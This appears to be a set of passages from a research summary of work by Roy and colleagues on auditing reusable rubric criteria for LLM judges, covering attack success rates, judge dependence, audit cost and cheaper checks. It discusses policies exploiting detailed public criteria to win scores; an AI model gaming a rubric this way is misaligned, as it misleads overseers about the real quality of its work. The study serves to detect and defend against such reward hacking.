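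Roy and colleagues attribute the high rate of successful attacks before repair to the list's specific criteria, which gave the attacker a precise target. This is a drawback of making criteria both detailed and public. The absolute rates are uncertain, because people agreed with the checking model on only 73% of the violations it reported. As with *ImpossibleRubrics*, the rates don't show how often a policy that receives only scores would find the same weaknesses. Roy and colleagues leave using these lists in training to future work.

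The audit also depends on the judge and the preferences used. With the smaller Qwen3-32B as the judge, the list selected by preference did worse than no rubric. And if people prefer letters full of citations because they look professional, a criterion that rewards citations will pass the audit. Roy and colleagues therefore don't recommend this approach for rules that should override preferences, such as safety limits.

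Auditing 20 reusable criteria this way takes 10,000 attacks, which is practical for a list that will score millions of answers but not for a rubric that a model uses once. For one-off rubrics, a developer needs a check that takes less computation, such as a judge trained to reject misleading rubrics, as in *C2*. If "sets a deadline" keeps appearing in rubrics for deposit letters, the developer can add it to a library and audit it there.
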